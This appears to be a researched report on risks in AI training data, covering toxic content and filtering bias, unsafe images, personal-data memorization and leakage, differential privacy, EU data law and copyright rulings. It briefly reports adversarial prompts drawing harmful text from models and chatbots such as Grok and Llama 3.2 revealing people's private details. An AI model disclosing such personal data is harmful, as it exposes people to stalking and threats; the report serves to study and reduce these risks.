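A feature's entanglement is 0 when its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little toxic content will represent toxicity in a direction shared with other features, and pushing the model away from toxicity will damage those features too.

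Li and colleagues tested this on Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained each version twice. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% version than in the 0% version. A few parts of the network had become especially good at recognising toxic text.

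The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the models' activations away from the toxicity direction as they generate text. Supervised fine-tuning trains them on good example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains them to favour the better of two answers. The toxicity scores below are for one of two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

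| Method | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model at first, but less toxic after every one of these methods was applied to both. With strong steering, it was also a little harder to attack. Adversarial prompts drew harmful text from it 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the steered C4 model. Without steering, the prompts succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

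These numbers are less impressive on closer inspection. The toxic data improved the result of supervised fine-tuning, a very common method, by less than two points. Strong steering brought toxicity almost to zero but left the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. On the second set of prompts, the 4chan model with weak steering had a toxicity of 20.1 and a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model with medium steering had a toxicity of 20.4 and a loss of 2.72, so the toxic data gave only a small advantage there.

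The models were also small and saw at most 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Beam's pretraining. The toxic text came from a single extreme source. The benefit under steering peaked at about 10% toxic text and then shrank, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own best proportion by experiment. The baseline corpus, C4, already contained some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of its pages Toxic. A developer whose corpus already contains that much may gain nothing by adding more.

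The experiment therefore gives developers some reason not to remove every last toxic page, since the finished assistant may be no safer without the last few. It is a poor reason to add 4chan to a large model's training data. Text about misaligned AI raises a similar question, because developers may find it easier to train out a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

### Who disappears from the data

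Stranisci and Hardmeier measured a different drawback of filters, the removal of text that mentions people. They took five samples of Common Crawl, found the names of people with entries in Wikidata (a public database linked to Wikipedia), and looked up each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and counted the lost mentions.

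| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter (resembles Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
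| Quality filter (resembles pages popular on Reddit) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Toxicity filters usually remove women at a higher rate than men of the same origin, though the amounts are small. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whom these filters removed. The gap also depends heavily on the tool. Perspective API removed the four groups at almost the same rate, at least at the strict cut-off that Stranisci and Hardmeier used, while the profanity classifier removed Western women about four times as often as Western men. The list of slurs included "married to", a phrase that appears in many harmless biographies.

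Quality filters remove far more text and remove men at a higher rate, but they are bad at removing toxicity. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the corpus afterwards. Longpre and colleagues saw a matching effect in finished models, where their quality filters improved question answering but increased toxic output. A developer who reports removing "harmful or low-quality" text may be describing two filters that partly work against each other.

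People with Wikidata entries are not representative of people in general. Stranisci and colleagues also counted words for gender and origin, and found larger gaps than they had with names. Among sentences flagged by at least one of their four filters, the list of sexual words accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61% and 47%. The list of slurs lacks the words that people use to abuse transgender people, so it flagged sentences mentioning them slightly less often than sentences mentioning others, which means fewer false alarms but also less protection for them.

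Neither audit involved training a model on the filtered text, so they show who is missing from the data but not how the finished model treats those people. DALL·E 2 generated fewer images of women after OpenAI filtered its training data, which suggests that gaps in the data can carry over to the model.

### Rewriting instead of removing

Rewriting suits toxic text because a rewriter can change how the text is written and keep its subject. Sam and colleagues compared rewriting with removal in models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. All the models trained on safe text throughout. Some also trained on rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusal, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. One model trained only on safe text, which was equivalent to filtering out everything harmful.

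With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely of the pretrained models to comply with harmful requests. The safest models were those whose training included the rewritten text starting at the 20% or 60% point. Adding this text did not visibly damage the models' abilities. The model trained on it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for the safe-only model.

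These results favour rewriting over removal, but they don't show whether removal is better than doing nothing, because no model in the comparison was trained on the unaltered harmful pages. Models that started training on the rewritten text earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. "Harmful" also covered dangerous instructions as well as abuse, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to toxic manner.

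### Unsafe images

The evidence for removal is more direct for images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on sets of pictures that differed in how many were unsafe. The unsafe label covered nudity, sexual content, violence, hate, weapons and several other subjects. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe pictures.

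When none of the training images were unsafe, 16.6% of the outputs still were. That figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the natural share in the data, and to 25.5% when 5% were. It then levelled off, reaching 26.4% when 9.6% were unsafe. Every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures from harmless prompts, so filtering mattered only when someone was trying to get unsafe pictures.

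For a fixed amount of training, the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe images among 7.9 million, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe. With the same number among one million, 26.2% were. Removing a given share is therefore about as useful in a large dataset as in a smaller one.

The 16.6% that remained at zero is harder to explain. Friedrich and colleagues first suspected that their filter had missed some images, so they trained another model only on pictures that four different safety classifiers all accepted. It still produced 13.6% unsafe outputs. Most of their training pictures were computer-generated, but a model trained on filtered pictures from the web did worse, at 23.1%. Most likely, the model combines harmless elements, such as a man, a knife and a frightened face, into a harmful scene that was not in its training data. Replacing the component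 that interprets prompts with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced the rate to 9.6%, lower than filtering alone had achieved.

Later training undid much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small collection of attractive pictures, all rated safe by the four classifiers. The cleanest model's unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the new pictures made it better at drawing everything. It was still safer than the models with more unsafe training data, but by a smaller margin.

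Filtering also worked much better for some subjects than others. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed its share of the training data, while hate and self-harm content barely responded to changes in its share. Volume was also a poor guide to which category to filter first. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images at the natural level but contributed only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs, while nudity made up 27.9% and contributed 1.8 points.

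Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality, so it seems well worth doing. But the three quality measures don't account for who appears in the pictures.

### How far one filter goes

Treating data risks as one problem rests on five assumptions, two of which hold fairly well for toxic content. First, the harm is usually visible in the document, if the classifier processes enough of it to distinguish a quotation from an attack. Second, the harm comes mainly through the trained model, so filtering just before training is early enough, except for images that are illegal to possess.

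With toxic content, the link between exposure and harm is less direct. Reducing the amount of toxic text in the pretraining data makes a pretrained model less toxic, but the finished assistant also depends on post-training, which may work better if the pretraining data included some abusive text.

Using a single threshold for all toxic content is a bad idea. Deleting an abusive forum thread loses almost nothing useful, but deleting novels, court judgments and survivors' accounts removes writing that is hard to replace. A developer could filter out forum comments at a low toxicity score and books only at a much higher one, and rewrite borderline pages instead of dropping them.

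The effects of removing toxic content don't last, but deliberate misuse is less of a concern here than with weapons knowledge. Someone who retrains an open-weight model to write insults gains little, because anyone can write an insult. The bigger worry is that fine-tuning will accidentally weaken the effects of removal, which a developer can catch by testing the model again after each round.

Even a perfect toxicity filter would miss other risks, because text such as a home address can be a privacy risk without containing any offensive words. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built to check chatbot conversations, on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. Of the sentences it classified as unsafe, 35% fell under intellectual property and 34% under privacy.

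## Personal data

A polite and accurate sentence may be the most dangerous one in the corpus for a woman hiding from a violent former partner if it gives her name and street.

### Why an average leak rate isn't enough

If a model reveals personal data to the wrong person even once, that can be enough to harm the person the data describes, who may never have used the model. An average failure rate is therefore a poorer measure of this risk than of rudeness, where a chatbot that insults one user in a hundred thousand is clearly better than one that insults one in a hundred. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites the examples of US federal judges, who faced a sharp rise in death threats in 2025, and an adult actress whose legal name and birth date xAI's chatbot Grok revealed to the public.

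If a corpus contains ten million private home addresses and the finished model will reveal one in a million of them, the rate is very low, but anyone who asks can still get ten people's addresses. People also choose whom to ask about, and a stalker can keep rephrasing a question about one person.

In the policy brief *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues that models reproduce little of their training text, and that most of what they do reproduce appeared in it many times. People with large online footprints, such as academics and journalists, are therefore more exposed than private individuals. Stout concludes that rules treating a model as a store of personal records would hold back a useful technology to prevent marginal harms. This argument from averages is reasonable when deciding how much regulation the whole problem deserves, but it doesn't help a judge, who is likely to be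 among the people Stout considers most exposed.

Stout also counts phone numbers as predictable text, which models reproduce easily. The words before a number, such as "call me on", are predictable, but the digits usually aren't. There are ten million possible seven-digit numbers, so storing one takes about 23 bits, a tiny fraction of the capacity that Morris and colleagues estimated for large models.

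### What researchers have got out of models

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate more than 600,000 passages. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some of the 604 contained names, phone numbers or email addresses, including details that appeared in only one training document.

Stout gives the memorization rate as about 0.1%, which is the 604 memorized passages divided by all the passages. This assumes that the roughly 598,000 unchecked passages contained no memorized text. Dividing by the 1,800 checked passages gives 34%, which is no better as an estimate because the researchers chose those passages for looking suspicious. The study proved that extraction was possible but did not establish how common memorization was.

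Later work by Carlini and others confirmed the effect of repetition and found that memorization also rises with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. A larger model has more room to store text, and a longer prompt helps identify the passage the model is continuing. A test with short prompts can therefore miss text that the model has stored.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the corpus. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted passages such as biographies. Models memorize a password that appears once in a small corpus more readily than the same password in a large one. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive data in a larger corpus and to put it early in training. Dilution protects the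 people already in the corpus, but if the extra text is ordinary web pages, it also brings in the details of many more people.

The newest studies differ on how much personal data models reveal. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including athletes, politicians and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. It gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. These figures may overstate the leak, since celebrities' birthdays are widely published and a model can repeatedly give the same wrong address. However, the researchers got these answers through direct requests alone.

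Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are really guesses. If a prompt contains the name Anna Berg and her employer's web address, a model can work out a likely email address without having memorized anything. They measure the size of the hint like this:

c = length of the longest string that the prompt and the target share ÷ length of the target

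Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on personal data in 32 languages from the models' training corpus. Given the text just before each item, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The researchers used a score, c, to measure how strongly a prompt hints at the item by overlapping with it. If a prompt includes a ten-digit fax number and the phone number has the same first nine digits, c is 0.9. For the largest model, c averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.85 for the phone numbers, compared with 0.50 and 0.18 for those it failed to complete. When the researchers left out the prompts with strong hints, the success rate fell almost to zero.

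There is good reason to distrust any count of leaks that ignores hints. A correct guess also does less damage than a memorized secret, because anyone who knows how a company forms its email addresses can make the same guess. But the models were small by current standards, and the largest completed almost five times as many email addresses as the smallest. Even a rate near zero is an average, so it can't rule out that a model has stored a particular person's number.

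Evidence about public figures and email addresses reveals little about what models associate with everyone else. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) presents a tool that shows people what a model associates with their name, and reports tests with EU residents. The audit covered 50 features, including phone numbers, medical conditions and criminal convictions, according to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think*. For ordinary users, GPT-4o got 11 features right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages. A model can often guess someone's gender or language from the name alone, so these results are weak evidence of memorization. Even so, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names.

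### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers something that none of these tests can, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal because of one record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all the finished models that would reveal a certain address. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if in every such case

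P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. When ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. A larger ε means weaker protection.

A survey can work the same way. Suppose a tennis club wants to know how many of its 1,000 members have cheated on line calls. Each member tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat says yes with probability 3/4 and an honest member with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence about any one member, but the club can still estimate the total. If 400 members say yes, about 250 of those answers come from second tosses. The other 150 come from cheats whose first toss was heads,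 which suggests there are about 300 cheats.

For a language model, suppose that without a woman's record in the training data, the model would hit on her address by luck once in a million attempts. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits the probability with her record included as follows:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
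| 8 | 2,981 | about 0.3% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | no limit |

A company can describe its training as differentially private even when the guarantee means very little, so the claim has to include the value of ε.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight language model with a billion parameters that Google trained from the start using differential privacy (ε at most 2, δ about one in ten billion). The researchers prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even when they counted near-copies. Every other Gemma model in the comparison was trained without differential privacy and had memorized a detectable amount.

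The cost in quality was large:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Their privately trained model, VaultGemma, did especially badly on trivia, scoring less than a third of what Gemma 3 scored. That makes sense because many trivia answers appear in few documents, and private training limits what a model can learn from any one document.

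The model may also make up facts it doesn't know. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles from their titles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% correct claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, although OpenAI released it in 2019, before any of the Wikipedia articles existed. A model that doesn't know a real person's history may likewise invent one, which can harm the person in another way.

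In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The exact thresholds don't carry over to large models. VaultGemma learned some facts with ε at 2, partly because it trained on about half a million text sequences at a time, which averages out much of the noise. But this kind of training barely distinguishes between a rare fact about medicine and a rare fact about a private person.

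### What the guarantee misses

The formula protects a record, and the developer decides what counts as one. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text. If a fact about someone appears in k sequences, the guarantee for that fact weakens from ε to about kε. For the same woman, whose address the model would otherwise guess once in a million attempts, the limit rises to 55 in a million if her address appears in two sequences and to about 2% if it appears in five. If it appears in seven, the guarantee no longer sets a limit.

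Seven copies is a realistic number, since Sinha and colleagues report that their training mixture could include a document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. The formula describes the worst case, and their memorization test suggests that the model does much better in practice. Still, the guarantee is weakest for someone whose address appears on a dozen data brokers' websites, who is probably the person most in need of protection.

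Differential privacy can protect people instead of text sequences, but only if the developer knows which text concerns whom. In the post *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, Ted, a privacy consultant, calls working this out "fundamentally impossible" for data crawled from the open web. It is easy when the records already carry identifiers, as a hospital's patient files do. Differential privacy is therefore more practical for fine-tuning on such files than for pretraining, but using it only in fine-tuning does not protect what the model memorized in pretraining. Ha and colleagues think developers of mainstream models are unlikely to adopt it for whole models in the foreseeable future.

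By design, differential privacy also lets a model learn what is true of people in general. If a model learns that a dialect word is common only in one valley, it can guess where a user who writes that word grew up, even if none of that user's writing was in the training data.

### Redaction in four hard cases

Most developers rely on simpler treatments, and redaction is the most specific of them. How well it works depends on the kind of detail.

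*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as an association between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover from the model. A politician's name and a street in the capital are each harmless alone, but the link between the politician and their house needs protection. A developer can remove that link and keep the political information by masking only the home address beside the name. A filter that masked every name would produce a model that can't identify who won an election.

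A private person's address is easier to decide about, since masking it has almost no effect on the model's abilities, but it is hard to find. Phone numbers and email addresses follow patterns that software can search for, but a home address looks much like a shop's. Names are even harder to find. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models can miss ambiguous human names. For example, a tool might take Rose Field for a place and leave her name next to her medical history. Many other name-recognition tools also work better for some demographic groups than others, so redaction may not protect everyone equally. A phrase like "the village's only dentist" can also identify someone without a name.

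Ted dismisses redaction and deduplication as ad hoc protections that make an attacker's job only marginally harder. That seems too harsh for rare details. If a phone number appears on one page and the developer masks it before training, the model can't memorize it. The criticism is fairer for details that appear many times, because the filter has to catch nearly every copy.

Staufer notes that models can infer demographic attributes from word choice and phrasing. Masking can't prevent this, because the text never states the attribute. For example, a user who never mentions her age may reveal it through slang. The model can guess her age because it was trained on text from millions of other people, so removing her own posts from the corpus would not prevent the guess. A developer can train the model not to offer such guesses, but this changes the model's outputs rather than its training data.

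A working password differs from most personal data because its owner can make it useless by changing it. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched for passwords and access keys in every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI training data. Ayrey's company, which makes tools for finding such secrets, found 221,303 that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. One key came from code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. A research dataset included the conversation, and other datasets copied it about 18 times.

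Masking these keys before training is sensible, but revoking them is more urgent because anyone can download the datasets and use the keys without using a model. Once the owner has revoked a key, a model that outputs it does no harm. One of the keys gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering about 3.7% of the world's population by Ayrey's estimate. Revoking that key protects all those people at once. Personal details can't be revoked in this way, since a birth date is permanent and a home address changes only when the person moves.

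### What the GDPR regulates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing and deleting it. A company therefore processes the members' data as soon as its crawler downloads the tennis club's page, even if its software masks every phone number an hour later. In the United States, as Stout points out, liability generally depends on disclosing or misusing data, or failing to protect it. Redacting personal data after downloading it can therefore deal with most of a developer's legal risk in the United States, but only part of it in the EU.

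Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Developers who train on web pages can't ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". This basis applies only if the company has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

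The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed in its Opinion 28/2024 whether a finished model is anonymous. This matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. According to the board, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

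The disputes over measurement therefore matter in law. A developer could cite Luo and colleagues to argue that models rarely reveal personal data unless the prompt contains most of it, and a regulator could respond with the case of Llama 3.2 and the federal judges. An average over ordinary text would probably not settle the matter, because the test concerns data about individuals. The test may also be harder to pass for an open-weight model, since outsiders can examine its weights as well as prompt it.

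The opinion also covers companies that train on personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the violation can make later use of the model unlawful too. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, although authorities can still act against the earlier processing. So developers have a legal reason to prevent memorization even when they doubt that anyone will try to extract the data.

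People can also ask a company to erase their data, for instance if the company processed it unlawfully or if they have successfully objected to its use. The company can delete the tennis club's page from its corpus if it can find every copy, but removing the data from a model's weights is harder. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to take out one person's contribution. Unlearning might suppress the data, though not reliably. A request can also be awkward to make, because someone who wants a model to stop revealing her address may have to confirm to somebody that the address is real.

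### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering whether to make it easier to train AI on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One new article, 88c, would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data with names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a company that couldn't identify the people in it.

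The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position on the AI article. *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (Agence Europe, 2026) reported that their April 2026 draft opposed it, whereas the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had supported it on condition that it included safeguards. The Council's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), shows that the negotiating position agreed on 21 October 2026 included a version of the article, numbered 88bis.

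Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the result allows companies to train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, with a right to object, and calls this legal basis rather shaky. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training, according to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

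In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies*, Max Schrems's privacy group, noyb (2026), objects that the Council's text would assume a company's interest prevails whenever it uses personal data "in the context of AI". This would include data about people who have never been its customers, and chats or social media posts from decades ago. The text mentions the right to object and a company's duty to take suitable technical measures, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. It also expects most of the benefit to go to large American companies, which already hold the most data.

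The dispute is about whether a company would still have to weigh its own interest against people's rights in each case. If so, the article would mostly confirm the EDPB's 2024 position that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training. ztfr.eu took this view of the Commission's original version, saying it would clarify the law without transforming it. If the law instead presumed that the company's interest prevails, as noyb fears, people would lose the protection that applies before training. They would have to rely mainly on the right to object, which is of little use to people who don't know that their data is in a corpus.

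Reports differ on how Germany voted on the Council's position. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, while noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and the Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027. It can then begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission, and the current GDPR applies until those succeed. If Article 88bis passes, it will affect whether a company may train on the tennis club's page, but a member who objects after training has finished will still depend on whether the company can make the model stop outputting her number.

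## Copyrighted works

Software can spot most phone numbers by their format, but nothing in a novel's text shows whether a developer bought it, licensed it or downloaded it from a pirate site. The law may treat those copies differently.

### What the wording doesn't show

George Orwell died in 1950, and British copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so anyone in Britain has been free to copy *Nineteen Eighty-Four* since 2021. US copyright in books of that period lasts for 95 years from publication, so the same text stays in copyright there until the end of 2044.

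Whether copyright protects a sentence can depend on the document it appears in. Anyone may copy a US court opinion, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes that its legal research service, Westlaw, adds to these opinions. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law, and Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language when writing them. When Thomson Reuters sued a start-up called ROSS Intelligence for copying headnotes, the trial judge compared 2,830 of them with the opinions they summarised and with similar questions in ROSS's training data. In 2,243 cases, the question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that the judge found copying beyond reasonable dispute. A classifier that processes one document at a time could not make this comparison, because it would have only one of the three texts.

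The text of a work doesn't show whether a company has permission to mine it. EU law generally lets companies mine text that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form. If a newspaper adds such a reservation, it changes what a crawler may do with the newspaper's archive, even though the archived text stays the same.

### Three possible wrongs

A developer may wrong a novelist by obtaining their book unlawfully, by training on it, or by running a model that reproduces it. Each can happen without the others. For example, a company can download a pirated library and never train on it, or pay for every book and still end up with a model that reproduces whole chapters.

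In the United States, AI companies sued for copyright infringement usually argue fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. A purpose very different from the original's, which lawyers call transformative, counts in the defendant's favour. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026, but few have produced a ruling on fair use.

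The main rulings, in the United States and elsewhere, addressed different wrongs:

| Case | Obtaining the copy | Training | Reproducing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (California, June 2025) | Buying books was lawful; keeping a pirated library was not fair use | Fair use | Not at issue |
| Kadrey v. Meta (California, June 2025) | Treated as a step towards training | Fair use on the evidence in this case | Very little: at most 50 words of any plaintiff's book |
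| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, November 2025) | No ruling | Exception for data mining doesn't cover memorized lyrics | Infringement, both in the model and in its outputs |
| Getty v. Stability AI (London, November 2025) | No ruling | Getty dropped the claim | Getty dropped the claim about outputs; the model itself is not an infringing copy |
| GEMA v. Suno (Munich, July 2026) | No lawful access | Infringement | Infringement, both in the model and in its outputs |
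| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS (US appeals court, September 2026) | No separate ruling | Not fair use | Not at issue |

### The American rulings

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and piracy. He found that AI companies could train on books they had legally bought, but that this did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. A new judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

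The settlement's terms draw the same distinctions. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past pirating and copying, but kept any claims over past outputs and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025. The $3,000 therefore compensates them for the inputs alone. It is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so writers of many other pirated books got nothing. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals by early September, two from law firms that wanted a share of the fees and one from an author who objected to the terms.

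Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same California court, decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Alsup's ruling and reasoned differently. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of the training, whereas Alsup had treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. Chhabria also thought that training on protected books without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a harm now known as market dilution. Meta won because the authors who sued had not offered evidence of such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes this to "poor lawyering" and notes that other issues in the case are due for trial.

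Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer who buys every book has dealt with most of the risk, but Judge Chhabria's reasoning implies that buying the books doesn't help much if the trained model can write thousands of romances that compete with them.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) is the first case in which a US appeals court has ruled on fair use in AI training. ROSS wanted a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 practice memos, often turning a Westlaw headnote into the question and using the passages Westlaw had linked to it as the best answers. The finished tool showed users only the opinions, which nobody owns, but ROSS still lost. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes showed a "creative spark" and that ROSS had used them for a purpose very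 similar to Westlaw's, hoping to compete directly with it.

Rights holders and their critics disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan, of the Copyright Alliance, stated the rights holders' view in the headline *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Before the ruling, Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) pointed out that headnotes involve relatively little creativity and that ROSS competed more directly with its source than a chatbot does.

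Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The panel ruled against ROSS even though its tool never showed users a headnote, so filtering the tool's outputs would not have changed the result.

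### The case against OpenAI

The biggest American case was still undecided in mid-November 2026. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is hearing about a dozen combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft, and the parties have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, and the US government has backed OpenAI on fair use. The ROSS decision does not bind Stein because New York is in a different appeals circuit.

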